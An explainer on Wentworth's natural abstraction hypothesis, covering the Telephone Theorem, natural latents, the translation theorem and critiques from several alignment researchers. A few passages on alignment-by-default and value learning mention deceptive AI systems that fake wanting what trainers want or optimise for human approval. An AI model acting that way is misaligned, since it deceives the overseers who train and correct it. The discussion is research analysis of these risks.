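# The natural abstraction hypothesis

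## What the hypothesis claims and why it matters for AI alignment

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world allows summaries far shorter than a full description, and that many kinds of mind, human and artificial, learn roughly the same summaries. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), coined the name in 2020. Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, introduced him as an independent researcher who focuses on formalising abstraction.

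An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary of a system that keeps the information needed for some predictions and discards the rest. For example, a hundred-gram steel gear in a gearbox has about 10²⁴ atoms, each with its own position and velocity. To predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, an engineer needs only the gear's angle and how fast it is turning. Someone about to pick the gear up also wants to know its temperature. The jitter of one particular atom doesn't help anyone predict what happens a metre away, because the random motion of everything in between drowns out its effect.

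Wentworth set the conjecture out in April 2021, in a project introduction called *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, and divided it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters "far away" fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions (separate numbers) than the system has.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
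- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures, that is, minds built on different plans, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

If all three claims hold, a person, a robot and an alien mechanic would each have a concept of how fast the gear turns, but none would have a concept of a single atom's jitter.

Wentworth's informal argument for the first claim draws on the history of science. Billions of things, such as the phase of the moon, could in principle affect the speed of a sled on a slope, yet an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets the same speed every time. This is decent evidence that short summaries exist, but much weaker evidence that everyone must settle on the same ones. Wentworth classed the first two claims as empirical and convergence as partly a question to be settled by mathematical proof. He eventually wanted to build a kind of thermometer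 for abstractions, an algorithm that would take any environment as input and output its abstractions in a standard form, so that people could check whether they recognised them.

### Some vocabulary

The theory uses a few notions from probability, and the gear will do for all of them.

An observable is a variable you can measure directly, such as the reading on a thermometer pressed against the gear. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observables but that nobody observes directly. The gear's temperature is a latent that explains why three thermometers on different teeth roughly agree. A mind's ontology is the whole set of latents, or concepts, it uses to describe the world.

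Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x) is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). If the gear has eight equally likely speeds, the entropy of its speed is 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine it.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose the gear has eight equally likely speeds. It whines at the four fastest and hums at the rest, and a listener in the next room can tell only which sound it is making. Hearing the sound reduces the listener's uncertainty about the speed from 3 bits to 2, so the sound carries 1 bit of information about the speed. It carries almost none about the jitter of a given atom.

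To see what conditional independence means, suppose the gear is equally likely to be hot or cold, and each of two thermometers is right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. Before anyone looks, the chance that the second thermometer shows "hot" is 50%. If the first shows "hot", that chance rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But for an observer who already knows that the gear is hot, the chance is 90% whatever the first shows. Given the temperature, the two readings are independent: P(x₁, x₂ | T) = P(x₁ | T) P(x₂ | T).

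Wentworth's account of abstraction rests on the idea that the internal details of two systems far apart are independent of one another given short summaries of those systems. An electrical engineer can replace a resistor with the law V = IR because, given that law, the motions of the molecules in the resistor provide no more information about the far side of the circuit. The Telephone Theorem, his first result on information at a distance, and the natural latents he later defined with David Lorell both build on independence conditions of this kind.

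### Which parts can fail separately

The hypothesis contains several claims, though people often treat it as a single one to accept or reject. Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023) separate these claims in *Natural Abstractions*, after checking their reading with Wentworth in person. They treat abstractability as background and consider some version of it uncontentious. They see four further claims, all about minds, as the bolder part of the hypothesis.

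The first claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same fairly small stock of information. One mind may track a gear's speed and another its mass and temperature, but no mind tracks the vast majority of the information about the gear. Which systems count as "most" is still vague. Wentworth's working answer in 2023 was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures".

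Even if that is true, different minds could still use different concepts. Call the gear's speed ω and its temperature T. One mind might think in terms of ω and T, and another only in terms of the blend aω + bT for some numbers a and b. Varying a and b gives a continuous family of concepts, and each mind could use a different one. Jenner and colleagues therefore list separately the claim that the abstractions in actual use are roughly discrete, so that speed and temperature are used but the blends between them are not. They allow for some fuzziness at the edges, as long as neighbouring concepts remain distinct.

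Suppose the stock is both small and discrete. Humans and an advanced AI could still draw on different parts of it, with little overlap. Hence a third claim, that general-purpose minds can learn all the natural abstractions. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but picks it up from a handful of examples once it starts snowing. If that ability is general, an AI's concepts might be new to us without being permanently foreign. (There is an exception for concepts too big to fit in a human head.)

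The last claim is that humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of minds in question. This claim, too, could be false even if the others are true. Powerful AIs might converge on the same abstractions as one another but not on ours. Something like the natural abstraction hypothesis would then be true, but it would offer little reassurance about alignment.

A weaker version of the hypothesis would still be useful for alignment. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an overview from December 2021, uses John Maxwell's distinction between "unique" and "useful" abstractions. If abstractions are unique, there is one definitive abstraction for humans and AIs to converge on. Under the weaker "useful" version, several abstractions work, but few enough that an AI that learns many of them will probably learn ours. Many sciences have rival schools, which is much stronger evidence against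 the unique version than against the useful one.

### What it would buy

People care about trees, music and other people, none of which appear in fundamental physics. Giving an AI a goal that humans would endorse therefore requires translating from the human ontology into the AI's. The translation may be very long or may not exist if the two ontologies differ greatly, but it is short if the natural abstraction hypothesis holds.

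Wentworth developed this into a proposal in August 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He suggested that with very good interpretability tools, which show what goes on inside trained neural networks, one could find the AI's internal concept for what it should aim for, find the internal process that searches for plans, and rewire that process to work towards that concept. He called this "retargeting the search". It assumes that natural abstraction holds and that the AI has a general search process that can be given a new target.

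The approach is attractive because it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that training leaves a system with a goal other than the one its trainers intended. It does not help with outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, as Wentworth acknowledged. He expected that engineers would have to build the target from the AI's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and to repeat the process as training went on. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would be fatal.

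The second assumption drew the most criticism. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, debated it with Wentworth in the comments, in a thread that *Highlights* revisited in 2023. Shah argued that a system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of the intelligence lies in the rules of thumb that generated those plans, which training will have tuned to the old goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose endgame tables would become useless if its goal were changed from winning to maximising its pawns. Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a helpful guide whatever the start and finish. He added that employers retarget humans all the time, and cited a colleague whose duties ranged from neighbours'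 complaints to shipping books abroad by Christmas. Shah eventually granted that the kind of system Wentworth described was plausible and that he saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail on it, but he still expected real systems to be more specialised.

Another worry is that a search for a concept inside a model might find how humans judge the concept rather than the concept itself. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that a model trained on human text learns how humans judge whether something is a tree, because that predicts what they write, but has no comparable incentive to learn what is actually a tree. If the search targets human judgement, the AI will work towards things that look right to people, which is also a known weakness of training on human approval. The difference hardly matters for trees, but it could matter a great deal for a concept like "a good outcome".

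Despite all this, Wentworth has kept his basic approach. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, his periodic statement of strategy, he still aims to look through an AI's concepts for a good target and retarget the AI's search toward it.

### The luckiest case

Retargeting takes deliberate work. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asked whether ordinary training might do the job without it.

Wentworth noted that a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but finding the trees in it would take a lot of extra work. Neural networks trained for prediction, however, often have a single neuron, or a simple direction among a few neurons, that responds to trees. He explained that a network cannot track every molecule, so it keeps a summary of the information that matters at a distance. Human values are a jumble of evolved heuristics, but so are trees,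 so networks might represent values in the same way. Wentworth expected people to "have values" in roughly the sense that trees have branching patterns, as one component of the information in a natural abstraction. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

The next step depends more on luck. Developers train a second system on data about what people want, and give it access to the first. The data are always an imperfect proxy. If they are good enough, training leads the second system to use the first system's model of human values, which fits the data well. If they are too good, the second system learns to model the data-collection process itself, mistakes included. Wentworth admitted that there might be no level of data quality between good enough and too good. He gave this step a 10–20%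 chance of working, with deception as the main way it would fail. Multiplying that by his figure for the previous step gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10% in the short term. For the long term he said "maybe half that".

The 2021 overview was sceptical even of this, with good reason. An AI that can form the concept "human values" can also form the concept "what humans say about their values", which fits human feedback better. Wentworth replied that his 70% had been for the claim that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, and that he had since raised it to 85% or more. He said he was less certain that the values themselves are natural. The 2020 text, however, gives the 70% to "a simple embedding of human values", so it is probably best to take the later, narrower claim as his position.

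The narrower claim still has some use. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis*, an explainer from the site AISafety.info, says that if values take natural abstractions as inputs, this limits the form those values can have and makes them easier to find. Jenner and colleagues add that interpretability should go better if AIs have simple representations of ordinary human concepts. But as the 2021 overview observes, a goal that is easy to represent is also easy for a deceptive system to represent, and such a system needs a good model of what its trainers want in order to fake wanting it.

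### How other researchers judged it

Larsen and Lifland (2022) covered Wentworth's work in their survey of the field, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. They called the hypothesis very plausible for physical objects, and so possibly true of the inputs to human values. They wrote that understanding it would solve "ontology identification", the problem of matching an AI's concepts to ours. They considered research on abstraction promising, but cautioned that learned abstractions depend heavily on the environment and that an advanced AI may train in one very unlike ours.

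The survey's favourable verdict deserves somewhat less weight because Thomas Larsen wrote about 85% of the survey, most of it while Wentworth was mentoring him in a research training programme. The survey marks Eli Lifland's opinions separately, and this entry has none, so the verdict is Larsen's alone.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tried to trace to a single source his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. His best guess was that Yudkowsky "basically rejects" natural abstraction, "at least in the places which matter", and he cited Yudkowsky's 2022 description of AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth reasoned that if human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's ontology, nobody can specify human values to it, or even get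 it to follow an instruction as meant. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and might replace us with something that took fewer resources to run. Wentworth wrote that a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in that world, and he put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at 10–20%.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a milder view than the 2022 line. He expected some overlap between human and AI concepts that serve purely to predict nature, and would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less overlap for concepts about actions, and least for what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internal workings. An AI with nothing like effort, for example, may have no concept of "easy to understand." He said human values and corrigibility (a readiness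 to accept correction) are both heavily reflective. Wentworth's summary, with its qualifier, therefore holds up fairly well, except that Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can point an AI in any intended direction at all. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed on this, since he does not expect that ordinary training can do this either.

The reflective argument seems the most serious objection because it applies to the concepts that alignment needs, even if the hypothesis holds for the gear. A gear's speed is a fact about the gear, but whether a joke is funny depends on what happens in the listener's head, and love depends on attachments that evolution built into one lineage of primates. A mind with a different architecture has no obvious reason to use the same concepts. The best reply in the thread was that human heads are part of the environment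 too, so anything that has to predict people will find it efficient to model them as pursuing goals, and will represent those goals somewhere. That seems right, but it shows only that the AI would know about humour and love. The same commenter saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to be related to them.

Charlie Steiner suggested that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for the idea to be useful. What people choose, what they say they want and what they would want after long reflection are all compact ways of predicting human behaviour, and each could reasonably be called "human values". *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* answers that naturalness comes in degrees, and that AI systems will mostly use whichever version efficient learning algorithms favour most. Even if that is right, the most natural version need not be the one that people would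 want an AI to optimise. The reply guesses that it would not be exactly that one, though its author expresses little confidence.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align an AI that works like a human brain, thinks the research does not address the most important bottlenecks. An alien might talk with us for a month, come to share our exact concept of happiness, and still not care about happiness. Wentworth replies in the 2023 version of *The Plan* that abstraction is a bottleneck for many approaches, because nobody can write a target into an AI's concept-language without first being able to read that language. Making the AI care about the target then requires retargeting, which depends on the assumption that Shah disputed.

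## Information at a distance and the first attempts at proof

In his mathematics, Wentworth narrows the idea of abstraction to keeping the information that is relevant "far away", as he put it in his slides for the Topos Institute, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. Far away can mean a long distance, a long time or many causal steps.

A sealed, insulated box of gas shows why so little information gets that far. Each collision between molecules magnifies small differences in their paths, so an error in the tenth decimal place of one molecule's position soon makes it impossible to predict where any molecule will be. Quantum uncertainty ensures that there is always some error. But collisions cannot change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. Someone predicting the state of the gas next week needs those three numbers, and no other information about its current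 state would help.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, explained the appeal of this idea by asking how fast molecule number 57 in a gas will be moving after a long time. A being that knew every starting position exactly and could simulate every collision would get the right answer. Anyone else can do no better than a statistical spread of velocities that depends only on the average energy, so even a superintelligence without those abilities has to use energy or something equivalent. The hope is that concepts like "tree" and "window" are a bit like energy in this way.

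Physical chaos clearly does not account for all human abstractions, and Wentworth agreed when a commenter raised a counterexample. Historians use the concept of accuracy without trouble, the commenter pointed out, even though perhaps nothing in the physical world now depends on whether an ancient document is accurate.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth first tried to compute these summaries by treating a system's behaviour as linear within small regions. This failed because a chaotic system leaves any small region and later returns close to where it started, so one cannot tell from the region alone which information chaos will destroy. In 2021 he found a more general result and named it after the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line.

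The original message M₀ and the later messages M₁, M₂ and so on form a Markov chain, in which each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In a physical system the "messages" are layers, such as successive shells of air around a hot toaster or snapshots of a gas at successive times. Each layer must separate everything before it from everything after it, so that no influence can skip a layer.

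The proof begins with the fact that no player can know more about M₀ than the previous player did (I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ)). Since mutual information also cannot be negative, it must approach a limit, so after enough players any further losses are tiny.

The information about M₀ lost between step n and step n+k equals I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ), which is how much more someone who knows Mₙ₊ₖ would learn about M₀ from Mₙ. Mₙ₊ₖ depends on M₀ only through Mₙ, so it adds nothing about M₀ for someone who already knows Mₙ. When the loss is close to zero, someone who knows only Mₙ and someone who knows only Mₙ₊ₖ must therefore hold nearly the same beliefs about M₀.

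fₙ(Mₙ) denotes those beliefs, the probability distribution P(M₀ | Mₙ). It keeps all the information in Mₙ about the original message, and when n is large, fₙ(Mₙ) ≈ fₙ₊ₖ(Mₙ₊ₖ). So whatever information survives is a quantity you can compute from either Mₙ or Mₙ₊ₖ alone, with almost the same result. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. Jenner, Lang and Chan wrote out a full formal proof in 2023.

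For example, suppose the message has two bits, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every player copies A perfectly but flips B with probability 0.1. After n steps, the chance that B differs from its original value is pₙ = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2. The message then carries 2 − H(pₙ) bits of information about the original, where H(pₙ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability pₙ.

| Steps | Chance that B is wrong | Information about the start |
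|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2 bits |
| 1 | 10% | 1.53 bits |
| 5 | 34% | 1.08 bits |
| 10 | 45% | 1.01 bits |

A 10% error rate is enough to leave only A by the tenth step. In the long run, information is either passed on almost perfectly or lost.

The "almost" is needed because information can survive even if no single step preserves it exactly. Wentworth's example is a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match it, each with a random error of about 1 mm, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each new piece, and so on. The strings in one round never exactly determine any length in the next. But after ten rounds there are 1,024 strings, and their average length differs from the next round's average by only about 0.02 mm. The average therefore converges, and it still measures the original string with a total error of at most about 1 mm. Wentworth suspects that all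 constraints that become exact only in the limit are averages of roughly this kind.

The theorem also suggests an easier way to find what information one part of a large model contains about a distant part. Calculating this directly requires summing over the possible states of everything in between, which is infeasible for big systems. Searching for quantities that adjacent layers share is still difficult, but much less so.

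### Two definitions without distance

The Telephone Theorem requires someone to choose the layers, and different choices can produce different summaries of the same gear. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth tried to remove this dependence. He started by observing that you can estimate a gear's speed from any small patch of it, and that once you know the speed, you can predict how every other patch moves. The speed is redundant because many parts of the gear contain information about it.

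He defined redundancy by a procedure that starts with variables X₁, …, Xₙ, their known joint distribution, and a value for each. The procedure picks one variable at random, replaces its value with a new one drawn from its distribution given all the others, and repeats this many times. The redundant information is whatever information about the original values remains in the final ones. If you erase one patch of the gear, the other patches determine how fast it must be rotating but not how its atoms jitter, so repeated resampling preserves only the speed.

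Suppose instead that the variables are a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, redrawing either variable from the other always gives the same value. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of introducing an error, as with bit B, and after a hundred redraws almost no information remains about how the coin originally landed.

Most real cases fall in between. If a stick is measured 10,000 times, with an error of about 1 mm each time, redrawing the stick's length and then the measurements shifts their average by about 0.01 mm. The shifts are random and partly cancel, so they add up to only about 0.1 mm after 100 rounds, but they reach about 1 mm, the error in a single measurement, after 10,000 rounds. Any finite set of noisy measurements eventually loses the information about the length. Wentworth therefore worked with infinitely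 many variables and hoped that a mathematician would later work out the order in which to take the limits.

His main claim was that distant parts of a system are independent given all the redundant information, whichever layers you choose. A single summary would then replace all the separate summaries from the Telephone Theorem.

In December 2022 Wentworth approached the question by considering how minds learn words. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. Each might or might not count as showing an apple, so picking out the right rule by brute force would take one bit per image. Toddlers learn the word from perhaps three examples. Wentworth concluded that they must have a latent that corresponds to apples before they hear the word, and asked which latents different minds would be likely to share.

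Wentworth's candidate was the smallest latent variable that makes the parts of a system independent once you know it. For trees, this would be the general facts about trees. Once you know them, studying one tree gives you no more information about another. Many useless latents also make the trees independent, including a complete list of every fact about every tree. Wentworth therefore asked for a minimal latent, Λ*, whose information about the trees is also contained in every other latent that makes them independent.

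The argument that Λ* must be redundant is short when there are only two variables. X₁ itself qualifies as a latent, since someone who knows X₁ cannot learn anything more about it from X₂, and X₂ qualifies for the same reason. Everything in Λ* must therefore be present in both. With more variables, the same argument works using all of them but one as the latent.

Λ* often does not exist. Take the hot-or-cold gear and its two thermometers, each right 90% of the time. All four combinations of readings are possible, so the readings have no information exactly in common, and Λ* would have to be empty. But the readings usually agree, so an empty latent does not make them independent. The temperature does make them independent, but it is not minimal.

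Wentworth fixed this by considering infinitely many variables and requiring only that any finite group be nearly independent of all but finitely many others. With infinitely many thermometers, the temperature qualifies, because you could discard any finite number of them and still work out the temperature exactly from the rest.

Wentworth counted the agreement between the three definitions (information at a distance, redundancy and minimal latents) among his main mathematical evidence that he was on the right track, but of the results connecting them, only the Telephone Theorem has a full proof. The claims that redundant information contains every Telephone summary and every minimal latent have only proof sketches. The claim about Telephone summaries also relies on resampling preserving the local structure of a system, and Wentworth told Jenner and colleagues that his proof of this was incorrect.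 He expected redundancy and minimal latents to coincide even in systems without local structure, but had not proved it.

### The exponential-family conjecture

Even if a summary is short, the details it omits might follow a distribution too complicated to store. Wentworth hoped to use a classic theorem from statistics to show that this distribution is simple.

To estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution, you don't need to keep all your data. The average and variance of the sample are enough, whether you have a thousand data points or a million. Statisticians call a summary like this a sufficient statistic. According to the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which dates from the 1930s, independent draws from one distribution have a sufficient statistic of fixed size only if the distribution belongs to the exponential family:

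P(x | θ) = h(x) exp(f(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ)

Here θ stands for the unknown parameters and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The data and the parameters interact only through f and g, which are short lists of numbers. The theorem needs some smoothness conditions, since otherwise you could pack many numbers into one by interleaving their digits.

Wentworth generalised this to variables that are neither independent nor alike, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. In this version, some variables can break the exponential form, but there are fewer than k²D of these exceptions if the summary has D dimensions and each variable has at most k neighbours. In a network wired like a circuit of simple logic gates, k is 6, so a summary of ten numbers allows fewer than 360 exceptions, even if the network has millions of variables. Jenner and colleagues formalised this proof too,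 apart from some technical conditions.

The theorem is correct, but the hoped-for link between it and abstraction has not held up. In *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), Wentworth conjectured that the low-level details of a system, given its natural abstractions, follow a maximum-entropy distribution. This is the distribution with the most uncertainty that still matches certain averages. Physicists use one to describe a gas whose average energy is known. Wentworth gave two partial arguments for the conjecture but said that neither was fully satisfying. Later that year he thought he had proved it, but the proof was wrong. By early 2023 he thought the conjecture was 80% likely to be false.

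Soares found a separate gap. Even if only a little information is needed to make distant parts of a system independent, there might be no short summary of what your observations reveal about that information. The generalised theorem assumes that such a summary exists, but Soares thought its existence was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed, said he had kept failing to distinguish the two conditions, and called this a great big gap in the theory.

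### The critiques of 2023

At the end of *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth wrote that the first part of the hypothesis, that a low-dimensional summary can represent the information relevant far away, was "basically proven", though he immediately added that he had not yet addressed the summary's dimension. Jenner and colleagues replied that the dimension was the central issue. The Telephone Theorem also applies to a chain that copies a trillion bits perfectly, where the "summary" is a trillion bits long.

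Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. Because physical systems tend to conserve only a few quantities, he had come to think of conserved quantities as inherently few. In his slides for the Topos Institute, he described the existence of low-dimensional summaries as an empirical fact. That description seems right, because the evidence for abstractability is still the success of science, as it was before the theorem.

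The critics also objected that all three definitions depend on how you divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles are either both near +1 metre or both near −1 metre, with small independent wobbles. Their positions are highly redundant, because you can roughly predict either one from the other. But you can describe the same system by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles, and these variables have no redundancy. The separation is near zero whether the centre of mass is near +1 or −1 metre, so knowing one doesn't help you predict the other.

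Wentworth answered that physics provides a preferred way to divide a system into variables, because direct interactions are local. In his view, it makes no sense to use variables that mix five distant patches of space, and how you describe the inside of each patch doesn't matter. A physicist who commented on the critique said that researchers studying how quantum systems come to look classical face the same problem, and that several of them also solve it by appealing to locality. Jenner and colleagues were not persuaded. They objected that physicists routinely use centres of mass, which combine distant parts of a system, and that a long series of changes to how small, overlapping patches are described can add up to one that mixes the whole system. Locality seems a reasonable place to start, but nobody had yet turned it into a definition that rules out bad choices of variables and keeps good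 ones.

A third problem is that information theory ignores how much computation a task takes. A well-encrypted file contains all the information in the original, yet is useless to anyone without the key. Two minds could likewise hold the same information about trees in forms so different that neither could feasibly translate the other's. This would satisfy the mathematics but not help with alignment, which needs translation to be practical. Wentworth agreed completely and said that for the past month he had mainly worked on how abstractions are represented. Another commenter thought the research also needed learning theory, since a claim about what all minds learn depends on how much data and computation the learning takes.

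The most damaging objection was that the theorems apply only in infinite limits. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but has no detectable effect in another galaxy. If the players in the two-bit example miscopy A once in every 10,000 steps, the message still carries about 0.98 bits of information after 20 steps, nearly all of it about A, which is plainly the right abstraction. After 20,000 steps it carries less than a thousandth of a bit. The theorem is correct about the limit, where no information survives, but it doesn't pick out A at the distances where A is useful.

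Soares ran into the same problem when he tried to apply the resampling result to windows. He built an example in which the mutual information for an infinite system differed from the limit of its values for larger and larger finite systems. Wentworth confirmed that this could happen. Soares then asked how he could learn anything from the result about windows, of which there are only finitely many. He considered the flaw fatal to the theorem as it stood, but thought someone could plausibly repair it.

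Overall, Soares thought Wentworth had good intuitions but oversold his results. He wondered whether Wentworth had meant the theorems only as suggestive, but Wentworth, who saw a draft, said he had not. Soares also doubted the larger hope. He guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would also include very many other natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which of them it used.

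Wentworth agreed with Jenner and colleagues that finite approximations were the right way forward, and admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected. He said he had deliberately kept his proofs rough because he saw no point in polishing a formal framework he expected to replace. Jenner and colleagues thought more precision would have got him to true results sooner, and they were probably right, given how many of the sketched links failed or stalled.

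In May 2023 Wentworth published a result for finite systems, developed with Lorell's help, called the Lightcone Theorem. It applies to systems in which variables interact directly only with their neighbours. If the resampling procedure runs for T rounds, influence can spread by at most one link per round, so any final variables at least 2T links apart are exactly independent given the starting values. When a reader said this looked obviously true, Wentworth agreed that it was, once you saw it. But there are as many starting values as variables in the system, so the theorem does not provide a short summary. Wentworth wanted to discard the part of the starting values that resampling destroys, but still lacked a good way to do this approximately. He later addressed the problem of approximation with the natural latent, the basis of the results in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025).

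## Natural latents and the conditions for translating concepts

In December 2023 Wentworth and Lorell published *Natural Latents: The Math*, which replaced the earlier definitions with two conditions that a finite system can satisfy approximately. They spent most of the next two years working out what the conditions guarantee, and their September 2025 paper presents those guarantees as a result about translation between two minds.

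Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the readings of some thermometers on a gear. Alice explains the readings by the gear's temperature, and Bob by some other latent, perhaps one that humans have no word for. Models with identical predictions can be completely different inside, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

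### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between two observables X₁ and X₂ if X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know Λ. For example, the two thermometer readings are independent once you know whether the gear is hot, and the rolls of a die are independent once you know its bias.

A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, in a photograph of a bicycle, any small patch of the frame shows the bicycle's colour.

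A natural latent is a mediator that is also redundant. A mediator has to include everything the observables share, but it may also contain useless extras, such as the roll of an unrelated die. Redundancy rules out anything that shows up in only one observable, although a latent that is only redundant may leave out some of what the observables share. The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by looking at those in another chunk some distance away.

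Both conditions can hold approximately. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the number of bits the observables still share once you know the latent. The redundancy error is the larger of the two values of H(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about the latent that remains after you see one observable. For the hot-or-cold gear, a thermometer that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, which is a poor approximation. But if each observable is a group of 25 such thermometers, a majority vote within a group is wrong only about once in six million times. This definition therefore works very well with fifty thermometers, while Wentworth's earlier one needed infinitely many to recover the temperature.

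The approximate version also largely answers the objection that the Telephone Theorem works only in infinite limits, because it can pick out information at the finite distances where that information is useful. If the players in the two-bit example miscopy B in 10% of steps and A in one step out of 10,000, A is a natural latent between the original message and the twentieth to within about 0.02 bits. A is not a natural latent between the original and the twenty-thousandth, because the later message leaves almost a full bit of uncertainty about A.

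### The translation theorem

The main theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any redundant latent Λ′. Given Λ, the observables X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything you compute from X₁ is independent of anything you compute from X₂. But you can compute Λ′ from either one, with the same result, so Λ′ must be independent of itself given Λ. This is possible only if Λ′ is constant given Λ, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

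With errors ε_med for mediation and ε_red for redundancy, the bound is:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell prove this by manipulating diagrams of how variables depend on one another. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* proves the same theorem more briefly, using ordinary information theory.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Because it is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. Because it is a mediator, it determines every redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. For example, a full record of the molecules between two chunks of gas is a mediator, and it determines the temperature. The temperature in turn determines whether the gas is above 50 °C, which is a redundant fact about the chunks. Any two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, as Celsius and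 Fahrenheit temperatures do.

So if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator, hers is a function of his. Only natural latents guarantee this, for the same reason that minimal latents are redundant. Bob's mediator could be X₁ itself or X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of each one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The second half depends on letting Bob choose latents that few minds would use, such as one raw observable as the whole explanation of two. If Bob's latents came from a more realistic class, other kinds of latent might translate too. The first half doesn't depend on this and is more useful. It also applies to successive scientific theories. A physicist who works with natural latents can expect them to survive in any later theory that makes the same predictions about the same things and fully explains how those things are related.

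The paper works through an example with a coin. Carol doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the batches exactly. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same one. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. This is roughly what we should expect. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so only the 6% or so of biases closest to one half leave any real uncertainty, and that uncertainty is at most one bit.

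The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. A tighter bound is half that, because the first batch determines its own median exactly. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. The median is not a natural latent, because knowing that a batch had 900 heads helps predict the next batch much better than knowing only that it was mostly heads.

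### How safe the assumptions are

Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only when the observables obey an exact constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are independent given the shared value. In a table with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂, this means that the rows and columns can be reordered so that the possible combinations form separate rectangular blocks, and that within a block, knowing the row gives no information about the column. The natural latent is the label of the block. Real data seldom look like this, because even a very rare combination can join two blocks, so nearly all the interesting cases are approximate.

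The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, June 2024) showed that nearly identical predictions are not enough. In its example, a channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, but allows one chance in 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) that it is unrelated noise. Bob is almost certain that it is noise, and allows the same tiny chance that it is a copy. Their distributions are only about 50 bits apart by the usual measure, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the amount of evidence that would persuade either of the other's view. The million-bit message is a natural latent for Alice, while Bob's natural latent is empty, so the two latents differ by a million bits even though each is accurate to about a billionth of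 a bit.

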